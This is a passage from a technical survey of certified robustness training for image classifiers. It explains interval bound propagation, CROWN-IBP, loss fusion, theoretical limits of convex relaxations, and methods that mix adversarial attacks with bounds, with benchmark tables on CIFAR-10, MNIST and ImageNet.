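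They also used IBP on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels, with all 1,000 classes and ε = 1/255. The network was a WideResNet, a residual network with unusually wide layers. It had 8 million parameters, fewer than the CIFAR-10 network, but 1.8 million hidden units.

| Training | Standard error | Error under PGD | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100.00% | none obtained |
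| Adversarial | 51.52% | 70.03% | none obtained |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

The IBP network's verified error of 93.87% guarantees correct answers on 613 of the 10,000 validation pictures, while a constant answer would be wrong 99.9% of the time. But the network classifies only 16% of unchanged pictures correctly, compared with 51% for an ordinarily trained network. The adversarially trained network classifies 30% correctly under a PGD attack, nearly twice the IBP network's share without an attack. IBP made training at this scale feasible, but the resulting classifier was too inaccurate to be useful.

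### Training a ResNet-34

In very deep networks, the growing width of the intervals can prevent training. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, note that in a network as deep as ResNet-18 the numbers can overflow before the program computes the loss. When they applied a training schedule like Gowal and colleagues' to an 18-layer network with skip connections, training diverged and accuracy ended at 10.2%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

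One remedy was to place a small box at a random position inside the allowed region, instead of growing a box around the original picture. The small box grew over many epochs until it filled the region. Training therefore started close to training on randomly perturbed pictures and ended as ordinary IBP. The 18-layer network then reached 28.5% accuracy and 20.5% certified accuracy.

Mirman and colleagues also added "abstract layers", which change only how the program computes the bounds, not the network's outputs. A correlation layer starts tracking the dependencies of selected neurons with zonotope symbols. A decorrelation layer drops some symbols and widens the intervals to compensate. These layers let the designer use memory for precision where it seems most useful. On a 12-layer residual network, a few of them raised certified accuracy from 17.7% to 19.6% and the time per epoch from 130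 to 220 seconds.

The ResNet-34 had about 748,000 neurons and 25 million parameters and needed only one abstract layer, before the final linear layer. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it reached 35.1% accuracy and 19.5% certified accuracy, and training took 176 seconds per epoch. A DenseNet with about 967,000 neurons reached 36.4% accuracy and 21.9% certified accuracy. Mirman and colleagues suspect that such networks are trainable because their skip connections provide short paths, so training can first find a small provable network and bring in the other layers later.

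These were by far the largest networks with useful certificates at the time, but they had lower certified accuracy than shallower networks. The 12-layer network reached 23.2% with its best training scheme, while Gowal and colleagues' large network reached 27% to 29% when Zhang and colleagues reran plain IBP on it.

### Intervals inside, a linear bound at the end

Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of bound in CROWN-IBP. IBP first bounds every hidden neuron. These bounds set the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU, and a single CROWN pass then runs backward from each margin to the pixels.

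CROWN-IBP avoids the quadratic growth in computation because it needs the linear bound for only a few outputs. With ten classes there are nine margins to bound, whereas a hidden layer can have tens of thousands of neurons. If a network has L layers of n neurons each, bounding every neuron with CROWN takes about Ln times as long as running the network. The backward part of CROWN-IBP takes about C times as long as running the network, where C is the number of classes. Each step back through a convolution is also a transposed convolution, which graphics cards compute efficiently.

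In exchange, CROWN-IBP loses some tightness, because wider limits on the hidden neurons leave more ReLUs unstable. The three-pixel network loses none, because it has only one hidden layer and IBP's limits are exact for the first hidden layer. In deeper networks IBP's limits are looser, though the final pass can still use cancellations that IBP does not account for.

The training loss uses a weighted average of the two lower bounds on each margin:

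β × (CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β) × (IBP bound).

An average of two sound lower bounds is also sound. In most experiments, β fell from 1 to 0 as ε rose to its final value, so training relied on the linear bound early, when intervals are loosest, and finished with IBP alone. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout only for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Test set and radius | Best verified error, IBP reruns | Best verified error, CROWN-IBP | Standard error of that CROWN-IBP network |
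|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.02% | 1.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% | 28.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% | 54.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 78.12% | 76.80% | 66.06% |

At 2/255, the verified error matches the 46.11% of Wong and colleagues' ResNet, and the standard error is about three percentage points lower. At 16/255, the verified error is lower than that ResNet's at 8/255.

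CROWN-IBP also made training more reliable. Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with each method. Under one schedule, the worst IBP network had a verified error of 97.93%, meaning that training had essentially failed, while the worst CROWN-IBP network had 76.66%.

Training took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with IBP. The largest CIFAR-10 network took about 25 hours to train on four graphics cards, compared with 11 hours for IBP.

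### Removing the factor for the number of classes

CROWN-IBP still needs a backward pass for every wrong class. That is acceptable for ten classes, but TinyImageNet has 200 and ImageNet has 1,000. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) removed this dependence on the number of classes with a technique they call loss fusion.

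Training needs an upper bound on only one number, the loss, which is log S with

S = 1 + sum of exp(−margin) over the wrong classes.

The usual method finds the lowest value of each margin and puts these values into this formula. Loss fusion treats S as the network's output and bounds it directly. Because exp(−m) is convex, over any interval it lies below the line joining its end points. Replacing each exponential with this line turns S into a single weighted sum of margins, which one backward pass can bound regardless of the number of classes.

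Fusion can also give a tighter bound, because the margins may reach their minima on different pictures. Suppose there are two wrong classes, with margins 1 + e and 1 − e, where e ranges from −1 to 1. Each margin can fall to 0, so the usual bound on the loss is log(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.10. But the margins always add up to 2, and the straight line that bounds each exponential from above is 1 − 0.432m, so S is at most 1 + 2 − 0.432 × 2 = 2.14. The fused bound is log 2.14 = 0.76, which is the exact maximum. Xu and colleagues prove that, given the same limits on the margins, fusion never gives a looser bound than the usual method.

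They measured the seconds per epoch on four graphics cards:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary | IBP | Linear bound without fusion | Linear bound with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer CNN, CIFAR-10 | 11.9 | 22.2 | 56.1 | 33.4 |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 14.8 | 32.4 | 132.7 | 55.8 |
| Seven-layer CNN, TinyImageNet | 56.7 | 112.1 | out of memory | 163.3 |
| WideResNet, TinyImageNet | 133.1 | 407.7 | out of memory | 635.5 |

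Fusion cut the time for the linear bound to about one and a half times that of IBP and made training on 200 classes possible. The software also derives the bounds for any network built from supported operations, including DenseNets and Transformers, so researchers no longer have to work them out by hand for each architecture.

On 64×64 ImageNet at 1/255, Xu and colleagues reached a verified error of 91.27% and a standard error of 83.77%. Their network was certified on 8.7% of the images, compared with 6.1% for Gowal and colleagues' IBP run. The standard error was nearly the same in both, so the computation needed for the bound had not been the main reason for the network's poor accuracy.

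### The costs that still bind

As of 2026, a training step with interval bounds takes a few times as long as an ordinary one, but a full training run can still be slow. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports that IBP training took 77 minutes for a CIFAR-10 network with just two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The paper's own method, which trains only on adversarial examples, was far faster, and the paper predicts that the difference will grow with network size.

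Tuning multiplies the computation required, because each setting tried needs another training run. When Mao and colleagues tuned existing methods systematically, almost all of them beat their published results, by margins as large as those usually credited to a new algorithm. Recent methods' advantage over older ones also shrank considerably. Kaulen and colleagues now use automated searches that optimise several objectives at once, which makes comparisons fairer but requires many more training runs.

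Verifying the trained network is another bottleneck, because complete verifiers remain slow. Gowal and colleagues therefore verified their ImageNet network with interval bounds alone, so any robust image that the bounds failed to prove robust counts as an error.

Architecture is a less clear-cut limit. Xu and colleagues' software trained Transformers on output bounds in 2020. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and real security, says that bound-based training could until very recently handle only a narrow range of networks, which is too strong as a claim about computing the bounds but closer to the truth about getting good results from large networks. Certified networks with a billion parameters exist, but they build the guarantee into their layers instead of propagating bounds. In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the seven-layer network had a verified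 error of 66.62%, while DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt, all slower to train, had between 67.57% and 68.25%. The WideResNet did better than the seven-layer network on TinyImageNet, with 84.14% against 87.31%, so extra capacity may matter more when there are many classes.

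## Why do looser bounds train better networks?

IBP gives the loosest bounds of the common relaxations, yet networks trained with it usually reach the highest certified accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with each of five relaxations, then certified each network at ε = 0.3 using the same relaxation as in training. The tightness scores come from a network with standard training, and a higher score means tighter bounds.

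| Relaxation | Tightness on an ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Hybrid zonotope | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, linear bound throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP also came first on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The only exception in the study was a fully connected network for Fashion-MNIST, which reached 41.1% with CROWN-IBP and 40.4% with IBP.

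All these tests used large radii. At small radii the order can reverse. Lee, Lee and colleagues found this with a shallow CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (2021). The table gives the network's verified errors, including those for their own method.

| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP, linear bound throughout | Wong and Kolter's bound | Lee and colleagues' method |
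|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.39% | 50.15% | 48.50% | 49.42% |
| 4/255 | 62.80% | 64.47% | 61.88% | 61.52% |
| 6/255 | 68.79% | 71.04% | 69.03% | 66.90% |
| 8/255 | 70.95% | 75.37% | 73.02% | 69.70% |
| 16/255 | 78.26% | 84.42% | 82.07% | 77.87% |

So what needs explaining is why tight bounds lose their advantage as the radius grows.

### Tight bounds are harder to optimise

The hybrid zonotope is always at least as tight as IBP, so it certifies every picture that IBP certifies on the same network. The best weights for IBP would therefore score at least as well under the hybrid zonotope, and a perfect optimiser would lose nothing by training with the tighter bounds. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem. The drop from 86.8% to 83.7% must therefore come from the search for weights.

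They trace the difficulty to two properties of the bounds, one of which is discontinuity. For example, a network might have a single input x between −1 and 1, a single weight w, and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. CROWN chooses the ReLU's lower line by comparing the sizes of the two limits on its input. When w is between −1 and 0, it picks the flat line, which gives a lower bound of 1. When w is just above 0, it switches to the sloping line, and the bound becomes w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero. At w = 0.1, the gradient reflects only the slow improvement from raising w, not the jump from 0.1 to 1 that would come from lowering w by 0.1.

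The hybrid zonotope's bounds jump at a different place, where a ReLU becomes stable. The relaxation then tracks how that ReLU's output depends on the pixels again, and the bounds suddenly tighten. The bounds from IBP and DeepZ have no jumps.

DeepZ's problem is instead the other property, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient and ask how complicated the output bounds are as functions of δ. IBP's bounds consist of straight pieces. DeepZ and CROWN multiply by the slope u/(u − l), which depends on the weights, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can multiply from layer to layer. For three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula gives an upper limit of 18 million on the degree. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

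Relaxations differ in many ways at once, so the table alone can't show that jumps in the bounds make training worse. For a better test, Jovanović and colleagues worsened IBP on purpose. In one version, they widened every interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount ω on each side. In a second, the widening varied between 0 and ω and jumped as the interval's limits moved, which made the bounds tighter but discontinuous. With ω = 1, the continuous version certified 80.0% of the MNIST test images. The discontinuous version certified 81.8% when the jumps were sparse, but only 57.0% when they were 1,000 times as dense. The bounds were about equally tight in both discontinuous cases, so the jumps are the likely cause of the drop.

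Lee and colleagues compared losses throughout training. At a target radius of 8/255, Wong and Kolter's bound started with a training loss of 0.85, against 1.64 for IBP, because the radius was still small. By the time the radius reached full size, IBP had the lower loss. The losses computed from linear relaxations also varied far more along the gradient direction than IBP's, and their gradients changed more abruptly from one step to the next.

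Lee and colleagues explain this with a limit on how much the gradient can change in one step. A linear relaxation bounds each output by a linear formula in the pixels, and two of the three terms in the limit depend on how that formula's coefficients change with the weights. IBP bounds every ReLU by flat lines, so its coefficients are always zero and both terms vanish.

Their own method follows from this. It works like CROWN-IBP, but chooses the lower slopes of the unstable ReLUs with a single gradient step that tightens the bound. This step tends to set slopes to zero, which smooths the loss. Setting all of them to zero also made the loss smooth, but it made the bounds too loose and worsened the results. The method had the lowest error of the four at every radius from 4/255 upwards, which supports the view that both tightness and smoothness matter.

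### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, address the optimisation problem by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over small Gaussian changes to those weights. They prove that, for any loss that does not grow too fast, this average is continuous and infinitely differentiable and has less sharp local optima.

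In the one-weight network, CROWN's bound has a slope of +1 at w = 0.1. Averaging the bound over noise in w with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the slope to about −1.6, because some of the samples fall below zero, where the bound is 1. The gradient then points towards the better region. Too little noise leaves the bad optima in place, and too much flattens the good ones.

No program can compute this average exactly for a real network. Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways:

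- PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) changes the weights at random in opposite directions, compares the two losses, and moves towards the lower one. It needs no gradient of the bound, so it also works for bounds that have none. It used a population of 256 samples and is practical only for small networks.
- RGS (randomized gradient smoothing) averages the ordinary gradients at a few randomly changed weights. With two samples it only doubles the work, and it runs up to 40 times faster than PGPE. But it can't register jumps. In the one-weight network it would give a slope of about +0.84, which still points the wrong way.

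The next table gives certified accuracies for a three-layer network. Balauca and colleagues used DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN. They verified every network with the same complete verifier, so the results don't depend on how well each relaxation certifies its own network.

| Test set and radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
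| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

Smoothing put CROWN ahead of IBP at the small radii. It closed most of the gap on MNIST at 0.3, but none of it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGPE is a limited test of smoothing, because 256 samples explore only a tiny part of the space of possible weight changes and the training runs were short.

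RGS made it possible to train larger networks. On a five-layer network at 2/255, CROWN with RGS certified 54.91% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 45.36% for IBP and 53.81% for the best competing method, a mixture of attacks and intervals. Smoothing accounts for only a small part of the lead over IBP, since CROWN with the ordinary gradient reached 53.16%. A wider five-layer network reached 59.34%, three points more than the competing method on the same network. This is below the 63.24% that Balauca and colleagues list for the competing method on CNN7, which CROWN takes too much computation to train. They add that discontinuity, roughness and sensitivity may not be the only causes of the paradox.

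### How IBP training tightens its own bounds

Difficult optimisation explains why tight bounds disappoint, but not why such loose ones work so well. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, answer this by measuring how loose IBP is on the network that training produces. Their propagation tightness is the ratio

τ = (width of the smallest interval that contains the true outputs) / (width of IBP's interval).

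τ is 1 when IBP is exact and near 0 when its bounds are too loose to be useful. For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the true radii are |W₂W₁|ε and IBP's are |W₂||W₁|ε. In the three-pixel network at ε = 0.1, IBP's interval is twice as wide as the true one, so τ is 0.5.

For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues estimate τ by calculating it for a box so small that no ReLU changes state within it. On a small MNIST network trained at ε = 0.05, this estimate was within 0.5% of the exact value for boxes up to the training radius.

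Each input can affect each output through several hidden neurons. IBP is exact on two linear layers only if, for each input-output pair, these effects all have the same sign, so that none cancel. The middle pixel of the three-pixel network violates this condition because it lowers the margin through one ReLU and raises it through the other.

This is a severe restriction. Suppose that no weight is zero, that brightening pixel A raises two outputs, and that brightening pixel B raises the first of them. Then brightening B must raise the second too. In general, a map from d inputs to d outputs has d² signs, but only 2d − 1 of them are free, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10. Training that pushes τ towards 1 therefore acts as strong regularisation, limiting which functions the network can learn.

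Random weights start far from this state. With two linear layers and 500 hidden neurons, τ is about 0.056, so IBP's intervals are about 18 times as wide as the true ones. Tightness is inversely proportional to the square root of the width and falls exponentially with depth. Shi and colleagues' initialisation does not change the tightness, because scaling the weights scales the true intervals and IBP's intervals by the same factor.

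Mao and colleagues prove that IBP training raises or preserves tightness in linear networks under two main conditions. Tightness must be the same for every pair of input and output, and the true intervals must be sufficiently less sensitive to the weights than IBP's intervals. A gradient step that reduces the extra loss caused by the box then cannot reduce τ, to first order. The proof doesn't cover ReLU networks, but experiments show the same effect in them. The table gives results for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network.

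| Training | Radius | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
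| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

COLT trains on a linear relaxation, while IBP-R and SABR combine intervals with attacks. Mao and colleagues took the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier papers. At both radii, standard accuracy falls steadily as tightness rises. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy, so the regularisation is worthwhile. At 2/255, plain IBP comes last, because a complete verifier can certify much looser networks and the extra tightness only lowers accuracy.

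Regularisation also helps explain why CNN7 has seven layers. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and IBP's certified accuracy on the training set peaked at seven. Deeper networks start with much looser bounds, so training has to restrict these networks more. Widening a network loosens its bounds more gradually, and accuracy on the training set kept rising up to 16 times the usual width, with diminishing gains.

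The gains from width are small on test images. Doubling CNN7's width raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 55.85% to 56.18%. At 8/255, Mao and colleagues' own results show a fall from 34.17% to 33.98%, although they write that extra width helped in all settings.

### What intervals can certify in principle

IBP training might lower accuracy because it searches poorly for a good network, or because interval bounds limit what any network can achieve. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove that no such limit exists if the network may be as large as necessary. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose lower and upper IBP bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on that box.

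The proof depends on choosing the right network for a function, since two networks can compute the same function and have very different interval bounds. For example, suppose a function is 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 after that. The network 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) computes this function, but its interval bounds are −1 and 2 when x lies between 0 and 2. The network ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) also computes it, and its bounds for the same inputs are 0 and 1, which is the function's exact range.

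Baader and colleagues cut f into thin horizontal slices and build each slice from small bumps, clipping the result so that its interval can't exceed the slice's height. Only a few slices can then contribute error. So for any accurate network that a complete verifier can certify, there is another that behaves almost identically and that IBP can certify. If training doesn't find it, either the chosen architecture is too small or the optimiser has failed.

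Finding such a network can be extremely hard. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most other activation functions, but the constructions produce exponentially large networks. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient construction works in every case. If a program could quickly turn any network into one with nearly exact intervals, a single IBP pass on the new network would give the approximate range of the original network's outputs. For outputs between 0 and 1, finding that range to within any error below ½ is harder than an NP-complete problem.

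*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves an apparently opposite result. Its data set has three points on a line, labelled negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. The intervals around these points first touch at a radius of 1. The paper proves that no ReLU network of any size or shape lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1.

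The proof uses the points −1 and 1, where the intervals meet. Such a network must be positive just inside these points and negative just outside, so its output at both is exactly 0. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network gives two inputs the same output, IBP's bounds for some box strictly between them contain that output. IBP's bounds for some box strictly between −1 and 1 therefore contain 0, so certification fails there.

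The two theorems are compatible because each radius below 1 has a suitable network, but no single network is suitable for all of them. For example, at a radius of 0.99, the function f(x) = 1 − |x| has the right sign at all three points and stays at least 0.01 away from zero over the three intervals, so IBP can certify a network with δ = 0.005. At a radius of 0.999, the gap shrinks to 0.001, and a different network with a smaller δ is needed.

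Mirman and colleagues propose that their theorem explains the poor results of certified training. That seems too strong, because certified training fixes the radius in advance, and the existence theorem applies when the radius is fixed.

They also prove a limit that does hold at a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The points lie two units apart with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For any radius α up to 1, IBP cannot certify such a network on 2/α + 5 or more points (rounding 2/α up). At a radius of 0.5, that is nine or more points. Adding layers avoids the limit, so it has little relevance to deep convolutional networks.

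### Barriers for tighter relaxations

Other impossibility results concern exact bounds, with no error δ allowed. The triangle around a ReLU is the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately, but it still fails to give exact bounds for the maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1. A network can compute this maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle's top side limits the ReLU to at most ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½, so the upper bound on the sum is 1.5, although the maximum never exceeds 1.

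Rewriting the network cannot fix this. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no ReLU network for such a function of several inputs has exact single-neuron bounds, even if the function is convex and never decreases. With one input, tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for more functions than IBP can. This limit therefore restricts IBP at least as much as the tighter relaxations that train worse, so it cannot explain why looser bounds train better networks.

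A multi-neuron relaxation constrains several neurons together. For the maximum, it can require the ReLU's output to be at most 1 − x₂, which gives the exact upper bound of 1. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that these relaxations also fail to give exact bounds on some networks, even when they treat every layer as precisely as a convex set allows.

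In their example, the two outputs u₁ and u₂ of a ReLU layer can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 at every reachable point but 0 at the midpoint, so the lower bound computed from such a set is at most 0. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes this error arbitrarily large.

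Considering several layers together does not solve the problem either. For any fixed share of the layers below 100%, one can insert enough layers that merely copy their input to separate the two halves of the example. Mao and colleagues therefore speak of a universal convex barrier, and prove two ways around it:

- **Rewriting the network.** Every ReLU network has an equivalent one that the most precise layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. The proof adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, so one must already know the answer to build it. It does show that multi-neuron relaxations, unlike single-neuron ones, leave every continuous piecewise linear function within reach.
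- **Splitting the input region.** If each piece is a convex polytope and remains one through every layer, the bounds on the pieces are exact, and the lowest and highest of them are exact for the whole region. Branch and bound, which splits a verification problem by fixing unstable ReLUs as active or inactive, never needs more pieces with this relaxation than with a single-neuron one, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer.

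Mao and colleagues suggest that training on multi-neuron relaxations may work better than training on single-neuron ones, but they leave a practical algorithm to future work. Such relaxations take even more computation than CROWN, and their tightness alone would not make the loss easier to optimise.

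## How are attacks and bounds combined in training?

Attacks underestimate the robust loss and interval bounds overestimate it, so a mixture of the two can be closer to it than either. In the earlier two-class example, the attacked margin of 0.4 gave a loss of 0.51, the bound of −0.3 gave 0.85, and the robust loss was 0.60. Adding three quarters of the attack loss to one quarter of the bound loss also gives about 0.60.

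In a real network, such a mixture may lie above or below the robust loss, so it is no longer a sound bound, and a training loss below log 2 no longer proves that the network is robust on an image. The final certificate is still sound because a verifier computes new bounds on every margin over the full box, regardless of how the network was trained. This is usually a complete verifier that uses branch and bound. It can certify much looser networks than IBP can, so training only has to make the network tight enough for this verifier.

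### Intervals on a small box

SABR, which Mark Müller and colleagues proposed in 2023, runs IBP on a small part of the allowed box, chosen by an attack:

1. Run PGD on the full box to find a picture x′ with a high loss.
2. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1, and move x′ towards the original picture until no pixel differs from it by more than (1 − λ)ε.
3. Place a box of radius λε around the resulting point. This box lies entirely inside the allowed one.
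4. Run IBP on the small box and apply cross-entropy to the resulting margin bounds.

With λ = 0 this is adversarial training, and with λ = 1 it is IBP training.

In the three-pixel network at ε = 0.2, an attack can lower the first pixel to 0.5 and raise the third to 0.3, which gives the true minimum margin of 0.05. With λ = 0.25, the small box has radius 0.05 and centre (0.55, 0.4, 0.25). Both outputs of the convolution lie between 0.05 and 0.25, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.05, compared with −0.15 from IBP on the full box. Both ReLUs are active throughout the small box, so the kernel gets a gradient, which it did not get from the full box.

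For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, even small boxes restrict the network too much. In this setting, SABR also shrinks the interval after every ReLU towards zero by a fixed constant, as Mao and colleagues describe.

### Intervals for the first layers, attacks for the rest

Because interval bounds get looser with depth, TAPS, also from 2023, stops using them partway through the network:

1. Split the network into a first and a second part.
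2. Run IBP through the first part, which gives a box of possible values at the split.
3. For each wrong class, run PGD inside that box to find the values that most reduce the true class's margin over it in the second part.
4. Apply cross-entropy to the margins found.

The box at the split contains values that no allowed image can produce, so it is too large, which raises the loss. PGD may miss the worst point in the box, which lowers the loss, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from SABR's small box instead of the full one.

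TAPS is slow because it runs a separate attack for each class. Melis and colleagues' formulas for the time per batch imply that, with eight attack steps, SABR takes about ten times as long as ordinary training. If the second part of the network accounts for a fifth of the computation, TAPS takes about 20 times as long as ordinary training with ten classes, and about 360 times as long with TinyImageNet's 200.

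### Mixing margins or losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, asked whether such elaborate methods were necessary. They tried three simple ways of mixing attacks and bounds, each with a weight α between 0 and 1 that stays constant during training. All three start by attacking the image and computing IBP's lower bounds on the margins over the full box.

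- CC-IBP (for "convex combinations") mixes the margins and then applies cross-entropy: L((1 − α) × attacked margins + α × IBP bounds).
- MTL-IBP (for "multi-task learning") applies cross-entropy first and mixes the losses: (1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss.
- Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which amounts to (attack loss)^(1−α) × (IBP loss)^α.

For the two-class example, the three losses are nearly the same at every α:

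| α | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| 0.25 | 0.587 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
| 0.5 | 0.668 | 0.684 | 0.662 |
| 0.75 | 0.758 | 0.769 | 0.752 |
| 1 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

De Palma and colleagues prove that, for the same α, MTL-IBP's loss is always at least as large as each of the other two. The choice between the three matters more when the interval bounds are very large. For example, if the attack loss is 2, the IBP loss is 10¹⁰ and α is 0.1, MTL-IBP's loss is about 10⁹ and Exp-IBP's is about 19.

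Fan and Li had already trained on an equal mixture of the two losses in 2021, as a baseline for a more complicated method. IBP alone certified 26.22% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 for their network, and 34.61% for MTL-IBP with the same α of 0.5. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to Fan and Li's layer-by-layer training schedule and to their own use of Shi and colleagues' initialisation and penalties.

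### What happens as α moves from 0 to 1

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it meets three conditions:

- At α = 0 it equals the attack loss, and at α = 1 it equals the loss from the bounds.
- For every α in between, it lies between those two losses.
- It rises continuously as α rises.

CC-IBP, MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and SABR all have this property, with λ serving as α in SABR. De Palma and colleagues proposed that a certified training loss works well because of this property more than because of its particular formula.

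To see the effect of α, they trained networks at many values and tested them on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Near α = 0, standard accuracy is high, but even a complete verifier can certify few images. As α rises, standard accuracy falls steadily, while the share of images IBP alone can certify generally rises. The accuracy a complete verifier can certify often rises at first and then falls, because the loss of correct predictions eventually outweighs the gain from making more of them provable.

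The best α depends on the radius. At 8/255 it was around 0.5 for all three mixtures. At 2/255 it was about 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and close to 0.1 for Exp-IBP, which was very sensitive to α. Complete verifiers are less effective at large radii, so the network's bounds have to be tighter there.

The benefit of mixing also changes with the radius. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark at 2/255, plain IBP certified 55.99% of the CIFAR-10 test images, while the mixed methods certified between 61.27% and 64.41%. At 8/255, plain IBP and all the mixed methods certified between 35.11% and 35.41%, but mixing still raised standard accuracy, from 48.51% for IBP to 54.28% for MTL-IBP.

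Tuning can matter as much as the choice of loss. On TinyImageNet, De Palma and colleagues' three mixtures certified about 26% of the images, while the best earlier figure for SABR was 21.36%, on a wider network. When they tuned SABR with the same care, it reached 25.85%, which removed most of the new losses' apparent advantage. Mao and colleagues also tuned every method, but their SABR result on the same test was only 20.96%, about five points lower.

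### Is a more accurate loss a better one?

The usual argument for mixing is that it approximates the robust loss more closely. De Palma and colleagues tested this with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, training on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and evaluating on the rest. Computing the exact robust loss is infeasible for such networks, so they took 100 images, ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin of each image, and computed the loss from the resulting bounds. They then looked for the α that minimised the sum of this loss and the standard loss.

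The most accurate training losses did not produce the best networks. At 2/255, the best α gave a training loss above the one from branch and bound, which is an upper bound on the robust loss, so the best training loss overestimated the robust loss. At 8/255, the best α gave a training loss below the one from branch and bound. This result is harder to interpret because 15 seconds of branch and bound may leave the bounds loose.

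A common setting at 2/255 also departs from the argument. De Palma's 2026 work on learning from robust teachers follows the earlier paper in running the training attack on a box 2.1 times as large as the one to be certified. A picture found in the larger box can have a higher loss than any picture in the smaller one, so the attack loss may no longer be a lower bound on the robust loss. Mao and colleagues describe the larger radius as a way to control the mixture more finely. In practice, researchers choose α and the attack radius by the resulting accuracies, and closeness to the robust loss is at most a rough guide.

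### Matching a teacher's features

Two methods from 2026 try to give certified networks some of the higher accuracy of adversarially trained ones. They use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both methods, the student is a CNN7, and the teacher is normally a CNN7 trained by adversarial training. Defensive distillation used a similar procedure, but here the student's robustness has to be confirmed by a verifier, and masked gradients cannot make a vulnerable network pass verification.

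De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the networks' features, meaning the values that enter the last linear layer. For each training picture, it works as follows:

1. Compute the teacher's features t₁, t₂, … on the unchanged picture.
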